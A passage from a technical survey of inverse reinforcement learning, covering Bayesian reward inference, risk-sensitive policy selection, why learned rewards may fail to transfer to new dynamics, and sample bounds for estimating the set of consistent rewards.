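For example, suppose the only possible rewards in the two-state world are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9, −1, 1, 0), with equal prior probability, and β = 1. Under (1, 0, 0, 0), the expert almost always stays in state 1 but picks actions at random in state 2. Under (0.9, −1, 1, 0), the expert plays action 1 about 73 per cent of the time in each state. If we see the expert play action 1 once in each state, the likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.53, and the probability of (0.9, −1, 1, 0) rises from 0.50 to 0.52. After 33 such observations in each state, that probability is 0.90.

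These two rewards predict different behaviour, so data can separate them. Rewards that predict the same behaviour have the same likelihood, so data cannot change their relative probabilities from those in the prior. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on the feasible set and is proportional to the prior within it, so the choice of prior still matters. A uniform prior over the hypercube favours some policies over others, which led Lazzati and Metelli to other priors with closed-form centroids.

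There is usually no formula for the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It walks at random over a fine grid of rewards:

1. Start from a random reward R and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward R′ at random. If the current policy is no longer optimal under R′, update it, which usually takes only a few steps because the rewards are so close.
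3. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D)/P(R | D)), and otherwise remain at R. Then return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk uses only ratios of these probabilities, so the constant that makes them sum to 1 cancels.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the walk converges in polynomial time if the prior is uniform and Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. The proof has a gap, because it drops the sum over actions in the likelihood, which varies with the reward. If β stays fixed, limiting Rmax also changes the posterior being sampled, because smaller rewards describe a noisier expert. Ramachandran and Amir call the limit harmless because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards, but rescaling doesn't recover samples from the original posterior.

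The experiments used demonstrations from two imperfect experts in random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. One expert had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method's reward estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value.

### Why the mean reward minimises expected regret

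A posterior over rewards still has to lead to one policy. A natural aim is the smallest expected regret,

E[ V⋆(s₀; R) − V(s₀; π, R) ],

where the average runs over the posterior. This looks expensive, since every reward has its own optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it is enough to plan once, with the mean reward R̄ = E[R].

The proof uses the occupancy measure. V⋆(s₀; R) does not depend on π, so minimising expected regret means maximising the expected value of π. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward, V(s₀; π, R) = d(π) · R/(1 − γ). We can therefore take the average inside:

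E[ V(s₀; π, R) ] = d(π) · E[R]/(1 − γ) = V(s₀; π, R̄).

The policy with the highest expected value is the one that is optimal for R̄.

The argument does not require d(π) to come from the source environment. The posterior describes the expert's reward, so the learner can compute occupancy measures with the target dynamics, or compare only policies that satisfy a constraint. Averaging therefore extends to new environments in a way that feature matching does not, although the result is only as good as the posterior.

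If the two rewards in the two-state example are equally probable, their mean is (0.95, −0.5, 0.5, 0). Under this mean reward, the return from state 2 in the target environment is 8.55 for moving and 5 for staying. These equal the averages of the returns under the two rewards, which are 9 and 8.1 for moving and 0 and 10 for staying. The expected regret is 0.95 for moving and 4.5 for staying. Staying becomes better once the probability of (0.9, −1, 1, 0) exceeds about 0.83.

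Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly, for any p-norm of the regrets across starting states. The argument works when we sum the regrets or average them over a fixed distribution of starting states. It fails for the norm that counts only the largest regret, because its expected value depends on which regrets occur together, and the mean reward doesn't contain that information.

### The mean or the mode

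Choi and Kim argued in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) for using the posterior mode, the single most probable reward function. Their main example is a chain of five states with rewards (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Action 1 moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action 2 returns to the leftmost state. The expert plays action 1 everywhere, which is optimal. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are zero and must infer the other two. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the best policy for the posterior mean plays action 2 in the leftmost state, contrary to the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, it plays action 2 in two states. The best policy for the mode agrees with the expert under both priors.

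An average of rewards can contradict the data because the Boltzmann likelihood gives some probability to rewards under which the expert's actions were mistakes. The feasible set of an optimal expert is convex, so an average over that set alone would stay inside it, but enough of these other rewards can move the mean outside it. This does not contradict the theorem, because if the expert may really have erred, departing from its actions can be the best choice. If we know that the expert is optimal, the likelihood should exclude rewards that make its actions mistakes.

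Choi and Kim also compared the mode with the sampled mean in gridworlds, using ten recordings of 50 steps. They had results for both methods in four settings, with 36 to 256 unknown weights. With the correct Gaussian prior, the mode lost less value in all four settings (0.16 to 0.77, against 0.50 to 2.21 for the sampled mean). With a uniform prior, it lost less in three. They measured this loss in the gridworlds where the expert had acted, so the results do not show which estimate transfers better.

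Using the mode also brings back the problem of choosing one reward. Choi and Kim show that several methods, including maximum margin planning without its loss term and the maximum entropy method, each compute a mode for a suitable prior and measure of fit. If the expert is optimal and the prior is uniform, every consistent reward within the bounds is a mode, including zero.

### The risk that the mean hides

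Two policies can have similar expected returns but very different worst outcomes, and the mean reward doesn't show the difference. In the earlier example, the posterior after 33 observations puts a probability of 0.9 on (0.9, −1, 1, 0) and 0.1 on (1, 0, 0, 0). In the target environment, staying in state 2 has an expected return of 9 and moving has 8.19, so a planner that uses the mean reward stays. But staying has a one in ten chance of earning nothing, while moving earns at least 8.1 under either reward.

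Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make this trade-off explicit with a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a confidence level α, it is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. At α = 0.9 it is 0 for staying and 8.1 for moving. In general, for a return X,

CVaR(X) = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)]/(1 − α) ).

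Their method, BROIL, then maximises

κ E[X] + (1 − κ) CVaR(X),

with a weight κ between 0 and 1. Setting κ = 1 gives the policy for the mean reward, and κ = 0 considers only the bad tail. With a finite sample of rewards from the posterior, this is a linear programme in the occupancy measure. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. They avoid the simpler value at risk, which is the return at the edge of the tail, because it ignores how bad things get beyond that edge and because optimising it is NP-hard.

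The best policy may be randomized. In the example, an agent that moves with probability 0.92 and otherwise stays permanently earns about 8.26 under either reward. This is the best possible CVaR, and BROIL would choose this policy for any κ below about 0.92.

Brown and colleagues first tried the method, without any demonstrations, on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 rewards drawn from the prior and α = 0.99, the policy for the mean reward never replaced parts. The fully cautious policy sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Policies between these extremes gave up a little expected return for much better returns in the tail.

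Their other test is closer to the problem of transfer. A demonstrator crosses white cells on a grid to reach an exit, and the learner must also decide what to do in a corner that the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest way out leads through red cells. The policy planned with the mean reward takes this shortcut. If BROIL measures a policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious policy avoids red cells completely. If it measures the return itself, the cautious policy crosses one red cell, because white cells may carry penalties too and a long detour crosses many of them. What counts as robust therefore depends on which measure the designer chooses.

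When returns were measured relative to the demonstrator's, BROIL had a higher expected return and a better tail than both maximum entropy and LPAL, a worst-case method by Syed and colleagues. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the posterior that BROIL optimises, which gives BROIL an advantage. If the prior or the model of behaviour is wrong, the computed tail is wrong too. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown dynamics.

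In more recent Bayesian work, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) look for a policy whose regret is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Their learner asks the expert to demonstrate from the starting state that should reveal most about its own mistakes. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations for finite worlds and a Boltzmann expert with known β. The bound is very loose. For two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9, β = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about 155,000 demonstrations. In a ten-by-ten gridworld with a nearly optimal expert, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero true regret within 50 single-action queries.

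This guarantee applies to the environment in which the expert demonstrates. Once the best action in a state is known, the first rule gives no weight to learning how much better that action is, even though the difference could change the best action under other dynamics. Bajgar and colleagues offer a second rule, which chooses demonstrations for information about the reward itself and would continue to select demonstrations that help measure this difference.

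## What demonstrations leave undetermined, and why it matters in a new environment (2017–2024)

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learned reward can explain the expert's behaviour perfectly and still fail when the dynamics change. They traced the failure to potential shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve behaviour only under the dynamics it was built for. To avoid this, they learned rewards that depend only on the state.

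### A reward that only copies the expert

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), alternates between training a policy and training a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from those of the current policy π. In the simplest version, its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) ),

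where f is the function to be learned. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so it approaches the soft-optimal policy for f with λ = 1. Training ends when the policy matches the expert's policy πE and the classifier can do no better than one half everywhere. This requires exp(f) = πE, and so f(s, a) = log πE(a|s).

This f is a consistent reward, but it is useless for transfer. If we put it into the recursion for a soft-optimal agent, the value of every state is 0 whatever the dynamics, because the expert's action probabilities add up to 1 and log 1 = 0. A soft-optimal agent with this reward therefore follows the expert's original policy in every environment, so learning this reward is no better than copying the policy.

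Fu and colleagues also give an example in which a shaped reward makes the agent choose the wrong action after the environment changes. From a state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and from both the agent returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. Moving these rewards one step earlier, so that the agent receives 1 for taking action a in S and −1 for taking action b, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But if the two actions swap effects, an agent with the modified reward still picks action a, which now takes it to B, and it receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

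### Rewards that depend only on the state

To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The second part, built from h, has the form of a shaping term, so it can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

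At the end of training f equals the expert's advantage, so for every possible step from s to s′

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Collecting the terms in s on one side leaves γ(V(s′) − h(s′)) on the other. The first side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h is the same in all states the agent can reach from s. The links extend this to all states. Hence h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant.

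The two-state world meets the condition on links, because state 1 leads both to itself and to state 2. If the reward depends only on the state, the first inequality for an optimal expert, r11 ≥ 0.1 r12 + 0.9 r21, reduces to r11 ≥ r21. An expert that stays in state 1 then shows that the reward in state 1 is at least as high as in state 2, so an agent that starts in state 2 of the target environment should move to state 1.

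Fu and colleagues state a similar theorem for random dynamics, but in that setting linked states are not enough to identify the reward. If every action leads to every state with the same probabilities, all states are linked, but actions have no consequences, so the expert's behaviour contains no information about a state-only reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying rewards that do not depend on the action.

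Fu and colleagues tested the argument in random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward could depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage function. When they changed the dynamics, planning with the state-only reward gave optimal behaviour, but planning with the other was only slightly better than acting at random.

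They also tested two simulated control tasks. In a maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then disabled and shrank two of its legs. The average scores over five runs were as follows.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
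|---|---|
| Policy retrained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policies retrained on rewards from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 and −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the undamaged ant | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, while the last two approaches failed to move it forward. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal. That seems overstated for the ant, since the true reward produced a score more than twice as high.

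The restriction can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. A state-only reward cannot penalize an action itself, for example for the effort it takes.

### The feasible set in three formulas

Without an assumption of this kind, the remaining ambiguity has an exact description. For all three models of behaviour, every consistent reward has the form

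r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a), summing over next states s′,

where V is any function of the state. Only the last term depends on the model:

- For an optimal expert, A(s, a) is 0 for the expert's action and any number that is 0 or less for the others.
- For a soft-optimal expert, A(s, a) = λ log π(a|s).
- For a Boltzmann expert, A(s, a) = β log( π(a|s) / maxᵦ π(b|s) ), with the maximum over all actions b.

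We derived the first formula earlier from the definition of the advantage, and Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues gave an equivalent description in 2021. Cao and colleagues proved the second. The third follows from a result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

For the soft-optimal case, recall that π(a|s) = exp((Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives Qsoft(s, a) = Vsoft(s) + λ log π(a|s), and substituting the definition of Qsoft gives the formula. We still have to check that every choice of V works. With the reward built from V, the recursion for the value becomes

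λ log Σ exp( (V(s) + λ log π(a|s))/λ ) = V(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = V(s), summing over actions a.

So V solves the recursion, and because γ is below 1, it is the only solution. V is therefore the value function of this reward, and π is its soft-optimal policy.

For a Boltzmann expert, the ratio of two action probabilities determines the difference between the actions' Q-values. The most frequent action in each state has the highest Q-value, V⋆(s), so comparing every other action with it gives the formula for A. Any V works here too, because the largest A in each state is 0, as the Bellman optimality equations require.

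Suppose λ = β = 1 and the expert stays in state 1 nine times out of ten. The terms for staying and moving are −0.11 and −2.30 in the soft-optimal formula, and 0 and −2.20 in the Boltzmann formula. The gap between the two terms is the same in both formulas, but the soft-optimal formula subtracts an extra 0.11 from each term to offset the expert's entropy bonus. In a state where the expert chooses the two actions with equal probability, it subtracts an extra 0.69. Because this correction varies from state to state, the two models generally lead to different feasible sets for the same policy.

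Cao and colleagues count how many dimensions of the reward a policy leaves free. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free dimensions, one for each value V(s). In the random worlds that Fu and colleagues used, a reward has 64 entries, and a noisy expert's policy fixes 48 combinations of them and leaves 16 free. Raising V by the same amount in all states only adds a constant to the reward, which is harmless in any environment, but the other n − 1 free dimensions can matter in a new one.

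An optimal expert's demonstrations determine the reward much less than a noisy expert's do, because each of the n(k − 1) actions the optimal expert avoids adds another number that can vary. In the two-state example, the feasible set is a plane for a noisy expert and a four-dimensional region for an optimal one.

These formulas assume that the learner knows the policy in every state. A noisy expert tries every action and so eventually visits every state it can reach, but an optimal expert may avoid some states. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states are effectively unconstrained, except that the rewards for entering them must be low enough to explain why the expert stayed away.

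Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the soft-optimal formula also depends on the entropy term. Other ways of rewarding randomness can lead an expert to give some actions zero probability, and such an action provides only an inequality, as an unused action does for an optimal expert. A regularised expert that must also respect a cost limit acts like an unconstrained expert whose reward is r minus a multiple of the cost. A learner that ignores the limit recovers this combined reward, which may not suit an environment with different dynamics or a different limit.

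### Two rewards that no demonstration can separate

In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −18, 2, 2) produce identical advantages for the expert's policy of always playing action 1. The policy's value in state 1 is 10 under both rewards, but its value in state 2 is 0 under the first and 20 under the second. Under the second, moving from state 1 gives a reward of −18 and leads to a state worth 20, so its Q-value is −18 + 0.9 × 20 = 0, the same as under the first. Under both rewards, moving therefore has an advantage of −10, and both actions in state 2 have an advantage of 0.

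An optimal, Boltzmann or soft-optimal expert therefore behaves the same way under either reward, with the same frequency of each mistake, so even unlimited demonstrations from the source environment could not distinguish the two rewards.

In the target environment, where action 2 leads out of state 2, the two rewards favour opposite actions:

| Reward | Stay in state 2 | Move to state 1 |
|---|---|---|
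| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| (1, −18, 2, 2) | 20 | 11 |

Whichever of the two rewards is correct, planning with the other gives a regret of 9. Both belong to the family (1, −0.9v, 0.1v, 0.1v), where v is the value of state 2 in the source environment. In the target, staying is worth v and moving is worth 0.1v + 9, so the agent should stay if v is above 10 and move if it is below. The right action therefore depends only on v, which is one of the numbers that demonstrations do not determine.

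The state-only assumption removes the ambiguity, but the inferred reward may be wrong. Suppose the true reward is (1, −18, 2, 2) and the expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1. The expert then stays in state 1 about 98 per cent of the time and chooses between staying and moving with equal probability in state 2. A state-only reward can explain this policy exactly if the reward per step is about 1.1 higher in state 1 than in state 2. In fact, it is 1 lower. The learner therefore moves in the target environment and incurs the regret of 9. The demonstrations can't reveal the error, because the inferred reward fits them perfectly.

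### The same problem in economics

Economists studied this problem in the theory of dynamic discrete choice, where a person or firm repeatedly picks one of a few options. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a forecaster cannot predict what people will do under a new policy from the old rules alone and needs to know the preferences behind them.

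In the standard version of the model, the agent receives a random bonus for each option in each period and picks the option with the highest total. For one common distribution of the bonuses, the resulting choice probabilities follow the soft-optimal formula. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that even if the discount factor and the distribution of the bonuses are known, choices determine the payoffs only after the researcher fixes the payoffs of one reference option. This matches the count of free dimensions. If we know r(s, a₀) for one action a₀ in every state, the soft-optimal formula gives

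V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a₀) V(s′) = r(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s), summing over next states s′,

which is a system of n linear equations with exactly one solution for the n values.

Researchers commonly set the payoff of the reference option to zero, which can affect predictions. Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is one of the two in the table. If action 1 is the reference, this convention gives (0, −10, 0, 0), under which staying and moving are equally good in the target environment. If action 2 is the reference, it gives (1, 0, 0, 0), under which the agent should move. Both rewards fit the same choices as (1, −18, 2, 2), under which the agent should stay.

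### Why transfer cannot be guaranteed

Skalse and Abate proved that such conflicts are possible for every change in the dynamics, however small. They also let rewards depend on the next state, r(s, a, s′), which creates a second kind of ambiguity. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, we can raise the reward for reaching one and lower the reward for reaching the other by the same amount without changing the action's expected reward or any Q-value. An expert of any of the three kinds then behaves as before.

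Skalse and colleagues had already shown that if the dynamics for some action in some state differ between source and target, the expected reward of that action in the target can be any number. The source and target probabilities of the next states differ but each set adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other. We can therefore choose rewards for the next states whose average is one given number under the source probabilities and any other number under the target probabilities.

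Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which the agent can go up, down, left or right. In the source environment the ground is slippery. An agent that goes right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. In the target, every move goes exactly where the agent intends. Here are two rewards that fit their description:

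- The first pays 1 for every step that ends further right, straight or diagonal.
- The second pays −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right.

Both rewards give the opposite amounts for steps to the left and nothing for steps straight up or down. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for going right, −1 for going left, and 0 for going up or down. On firm ground, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

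The general theorem covers every model of behaviour in which such redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, including all three standard models. It shows that if the source and target dynamics differ anywhere, some rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the source have different optimal policies in the target. A second theorem shows how different these rewards can be, using a distance that ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any expert policy, the rewards consistent with it include pairs whose distance in the target environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

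Two further theorems cover a change in the discount factor, for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, provided that the agent's action affects where it goes next in at least one state. A shaping term offsets a reward now against a reward later, and the two cancel exactly at only one discount factor. In the two-state example, (1, 99, −11, −11) fits the same behaviour as (1, 0, 0, 0) when γ = 0.9. If the learner plans with γ = 0.89 in the source environment, staying in state 1 is worth about 9.1 under either reward. Moving is worth 0 under (1, 0, 0, 0) but 99 − 0.89 × 100 = 10 under (1, 99, −11, −11), so under the second reward the agent leaves state 1.

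These theorems describe what is possible if the reward can be any function. They don't show that transfer usually fails. The smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the rewards have to be. In the grid, suppose the agent slips only 2 per cent of the time, equally often to each side. If a straight step to the right earns −1, each diagonal step must earn 99 for going right to earn 1 on average. A limit on the size of the rewards would exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate discuss a similar solution, which is to assume that the true reward is probably simple and use an algorithm that prefers simple rewards. A guarantee that holds with high probability may then be possible, but it would come from the assumption of simplicity, not from the demonstrations.

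The theorems about new dynamics also rely on rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to states and actions doesn't solve the problem, though, because (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −18, 2, 2) conflict even without that dependence.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues argue that a learner often has no need to identify the reward. It is enough if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. They treat the data as a function f of the reward and the intended use as another function g. For instance, f(R) could be the policy of a Boltzmann expert with reward R, and g(R) the best policy for R in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

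f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

If two reward functions produce the same data, anything computed from that data is also the same for both, so further processing cannot distinguish them.

In the source environment, the behaviour of a noisy (Boltzmann or soft-optimal) expert determines how the true reward ranks all policies. An optimal expert's behaviour determines only which policies are best, and only if the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. This difference matters when a constraint rules out the best policy. Suppose there is one state with three actions, the expert prefers the first, and a new rule forbids it. We can tell which of the other two is better from a noisy expert, who takes the better one more often, but not from an optimal expert, who takes neither.

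A new constraint is therefore harmless if the expert is noisy and the dynamics stay the same. A new starting state is also harmless, because shaping changes the value of all policies from any given state by the same amount. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied a similar question in economics and derived conditions under which the effects of a hypothetical change are predictable even though the payoffs remain unknown. For example, the effect of adding a known subsidy to one option is predictable. If two rewards differ by potential shaping, they still do after we add the same subsidy to both, so they lead to the same prediction.

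Other kinds of data can leave less ambiguity than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited human comparisons of short pieces of behaviour determine the reward for every possible transition, provided the probability of each answer follows a known Boltzmann formula. The rewards for impossible transitions remain undetermined, and a change in the dynamics can make those transitions possible. In the two-state example, the step from state 2 to state 1 never occurs in the source environment. A learner that has identified r22 there can use it in the target only by assuming that the reward for action 2 doesn't depend on which state the action leads to.

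Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learner must know the reward up to a constant for it to work under new dynamics as well as new constraints. Demonstrations from a noisy (soft-optimal) expert in a single environment leave the reward undetermined in n − 1 directions besides that constant. Cao and colleagues show that observing such an expert in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward in those directions too.

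## Estimating the whole set from data (2021–2024)

The formulas for the feasible set assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and the source dynamics exactly. In practice, it estimates both from limited observations, so it gets the set slightly wrong. Earlier algorithms picked one reward straight away, so the size of the error depended on the rule for picking. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues instead had the learner estimate the entire feasible set, leaving the choice of a reward to whichever algorithm the user prefers.

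### How errors in the data change the set

Every reward consistent with an optimal expert combines a shaping term, built from a value V(s) for each state, with an advantage A(s, a) for each action. Take a reward r from the true set and rebuild it with the same V and A but with the estimated dynamics p̂. If the learner knows which actions the expert takes, the result r̂ belongs to the estimated set, and it differs from r by

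|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| = γ | Σ ( p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a) ) V(s′) |, summing over next states s′.

For example, suppose that moving from state 1 in the two-state world succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the learner estimates 80 per cent. If state 1 is worth 10 and state 2 is worth 0, the rebuilt reward for moving is off by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. The error is this large because it scales with values, which can be 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the rewards.

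Mistakes about the expert's policy add another term. If the estimated policy includes an action that the expert never takes, the learner forces that action's advantage to zero. The learner needs to identify only one of the expert's actions in each state to find a close match for every true reward, but it must identify all of them to keep false rewards out of the estimated set. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state is enough for both.

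Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner has a simulator it can start in any state, and an expert it can ask for an action there. With N states and k actions, a learner that samples every pair equally often needs at most about

γ² Rmax² Nk / ( (1 − γ)² (1 − γ′)² ε² )

samples, up to logarithmic factors, to get the optimal Q-values in a target environment with discount factor γ′ right to within ε. The factor with γ comes from the size of the values, and the factor with γ′ from reward errors that add up over time in the target. Both appear squared because estimation errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples. Raising both discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000.

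Their second algorithm, TRAVEL, takes its samples where errors would matter most in the target. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that equal sampling needed.

### What this implies for a target environment

An error in the reward matters in the target environment only to the extent that the agent visits the states and actions where it occurs. Metelli and colleagues bound the error in the optimal Q-values by the reward errors added up along two policies, the optimal one for the true reward and the optimal one for the estimated reward.

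This bound helps if the learner chooses a reward close to the true one. But however much data the learner has, the feasible set also contains rewards that are far from the true one. To avoid this problem, the 2021 analysis assumes that every reward in the source's feasible set also explains what the expert would do in the target.

The assumption fails in the two-state example, because (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −18, 2, 2) both explain the expert but favour opposite actions in the target environment. More generally, a pure shaping term and its negative both belong to the source's feasible set, and one policy can be optimal under both only if all policies are equally good under them. The assumption therefore requires every shaping term from the source to be harmless in the target too, which is generally false once the dynamics change. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in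 their setting, because seeing an optimal expert choose an action does not show how much worse the other actions are. Their guarantee covers errors from limited data but not the ambiguity described in the previous section.

In their transfer experiment, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle, which pushes it back with probability 0.8. In the target environments, this probability was 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A copied policy did worse the more the target differed from the source, while a reward from the estimated set led to an optimal policy. However, the rewards in these experiments depended only on the state, which removes much of the ambiguity. The learner also needed a rule for picking a reward from the set, and here it picked the one with the largest minimum margin. In a test on random worlds, picking a reward from the set at random worked less well than picking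 by margin, by maximum entropy or by Abbeel and Ng's method.

### The distance between two sets

The 2021 guarantee concerns one reward in each set, fixed in advance. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues extended the analysis to all members at once, which requires a distance between sets. They use the Hausdorff distance. For each member of one set, we find the distance to the nearest member of the other set, and we keep the largest of these distances. We then do the same in the opposite direction and take the larger of the two results:

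D(R, R̂) = max( max over r in R of min over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂), max over r̂ in R̂ of min over r in R of d(r, r̂) ).

Here d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between two rewards in any entry.

Consider a world with one state and two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1. The expert always takes action 1, so the feasible set contains every reward with r1 ≥ r2. A learner that wrongly infers that the expert takes both actions gets the smaller set r1 = r2. The smaller set lies inside the larger one, so the distance from the estimated set to the true set is 0. But the true set contains (1, −1), and the nearest reward in the estimated set is (0, 0), which is 1 away. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1.

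If the estimated dynamics and policy are close to the true ones, the estimated set is close to the true set. The only complication is that rebuilding a reward with the estimated dynamics can push an entry beyond the size limit of 1. If rebuilding changes each entry by at most ρ, dividing the rebuilt reward by 1 + ρ brings it back within the limit. The result is still consistent with the estimated problem, because positive multiples of a consistent reward are consistent. Rebuilding and dividing together change each entry by at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which tends to zero with ρ.

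This continuity can break down when the learner restricts the form of the reward. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 0.51 and otherwise to state Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's choice implies that the reward in X is at least as high as in Y. Estimating the probability as 0.49 instead of 0.51 reverses this inequality. The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets is then at least 1, however small the error. If the reward can also depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action offsets the error.

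The state-only assumption that Fu and colleagues used to make rewards transferable therefore makes the set harder to estimate from data when outcomes are random. Requiring a minimum margin, as in maximum margin methods, can also make estimation fail. In another example by Metelli and colleagues, a small error in the dynamics leaves the estimated set empty.

### How many samples the whole set requires

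The 2023 analysis uses episodes of H steps without discounting, so H plays roughly the role of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose an algorithm must bring the Hausdorff distance below ε with probability at least 1 − δ in every problem. Metelli and colleagues prove that, in some problems, it needs on the order of

(H³Nk/ε²) × ( log(1/δ) + N )

samples, even if it already knows the expert's policy. The dynamics may differ from step to step, so there are HNk combinations of step, state and action to learn about. Values can be as large as H, so the learner must estimate probabilities to within about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² samples per combination. If the dynamics are the same at every step, one factor of H disappears.

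The N inside the brackets comes from estimating the whole set. For one fixed reward, the learner only needs the average value of the next state, and errors in the individual probabilities partly cancel out. But the set also contains rewards that give high values to exactly the next states whose probabilities the learner has overestimated. To be accurate for all rewards at once, it must learn the whole distribution over next states.

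A simple algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It takes one sample from every combination of step, state and action, updates its confidence bounds, and repeats until all of them are below ε. Its guarantee matches the lower bound only in growth rate. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 7 million samples, while the algorithm's guarantee requires about 3 trillion.

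Not knowing the expert's policy adds few queries if the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes randomises between equally good actions, the learner has to observe every action it uses, because missing one can change the set by a distance of 1, as in the one-state example. The number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/π_min, where π_min is the smallest probability with which the expert plays any action it uses. Without a known lower limit on π_min, no number of queries is enough.

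### Exploring without a simulator

A robot has to reach a state before it can learn about it. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first sample guarantee for a learner that explores under this constraint. They also compared the estimated set with the true set in both directions, which they likened to recall (the estimated set must not miss a possible true reward) and precision (it must not contain rewards unlike any possible true one). They measured distance by the loss in performance rather than the difference between rewards.

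The simple version of their algorithm, AceIRL, uses its uncertainty about each entry of the reward as an exploration bonus and plans to maximize the total bonus. The full version plans to reduce the uncertainty that will remain after the next round of exploration, and considers only policies that could still be optimal. In the worst case, both need about H⁵Rmax²Nk/ε² samples, the same as their bound for uniform sampling with a simulator.

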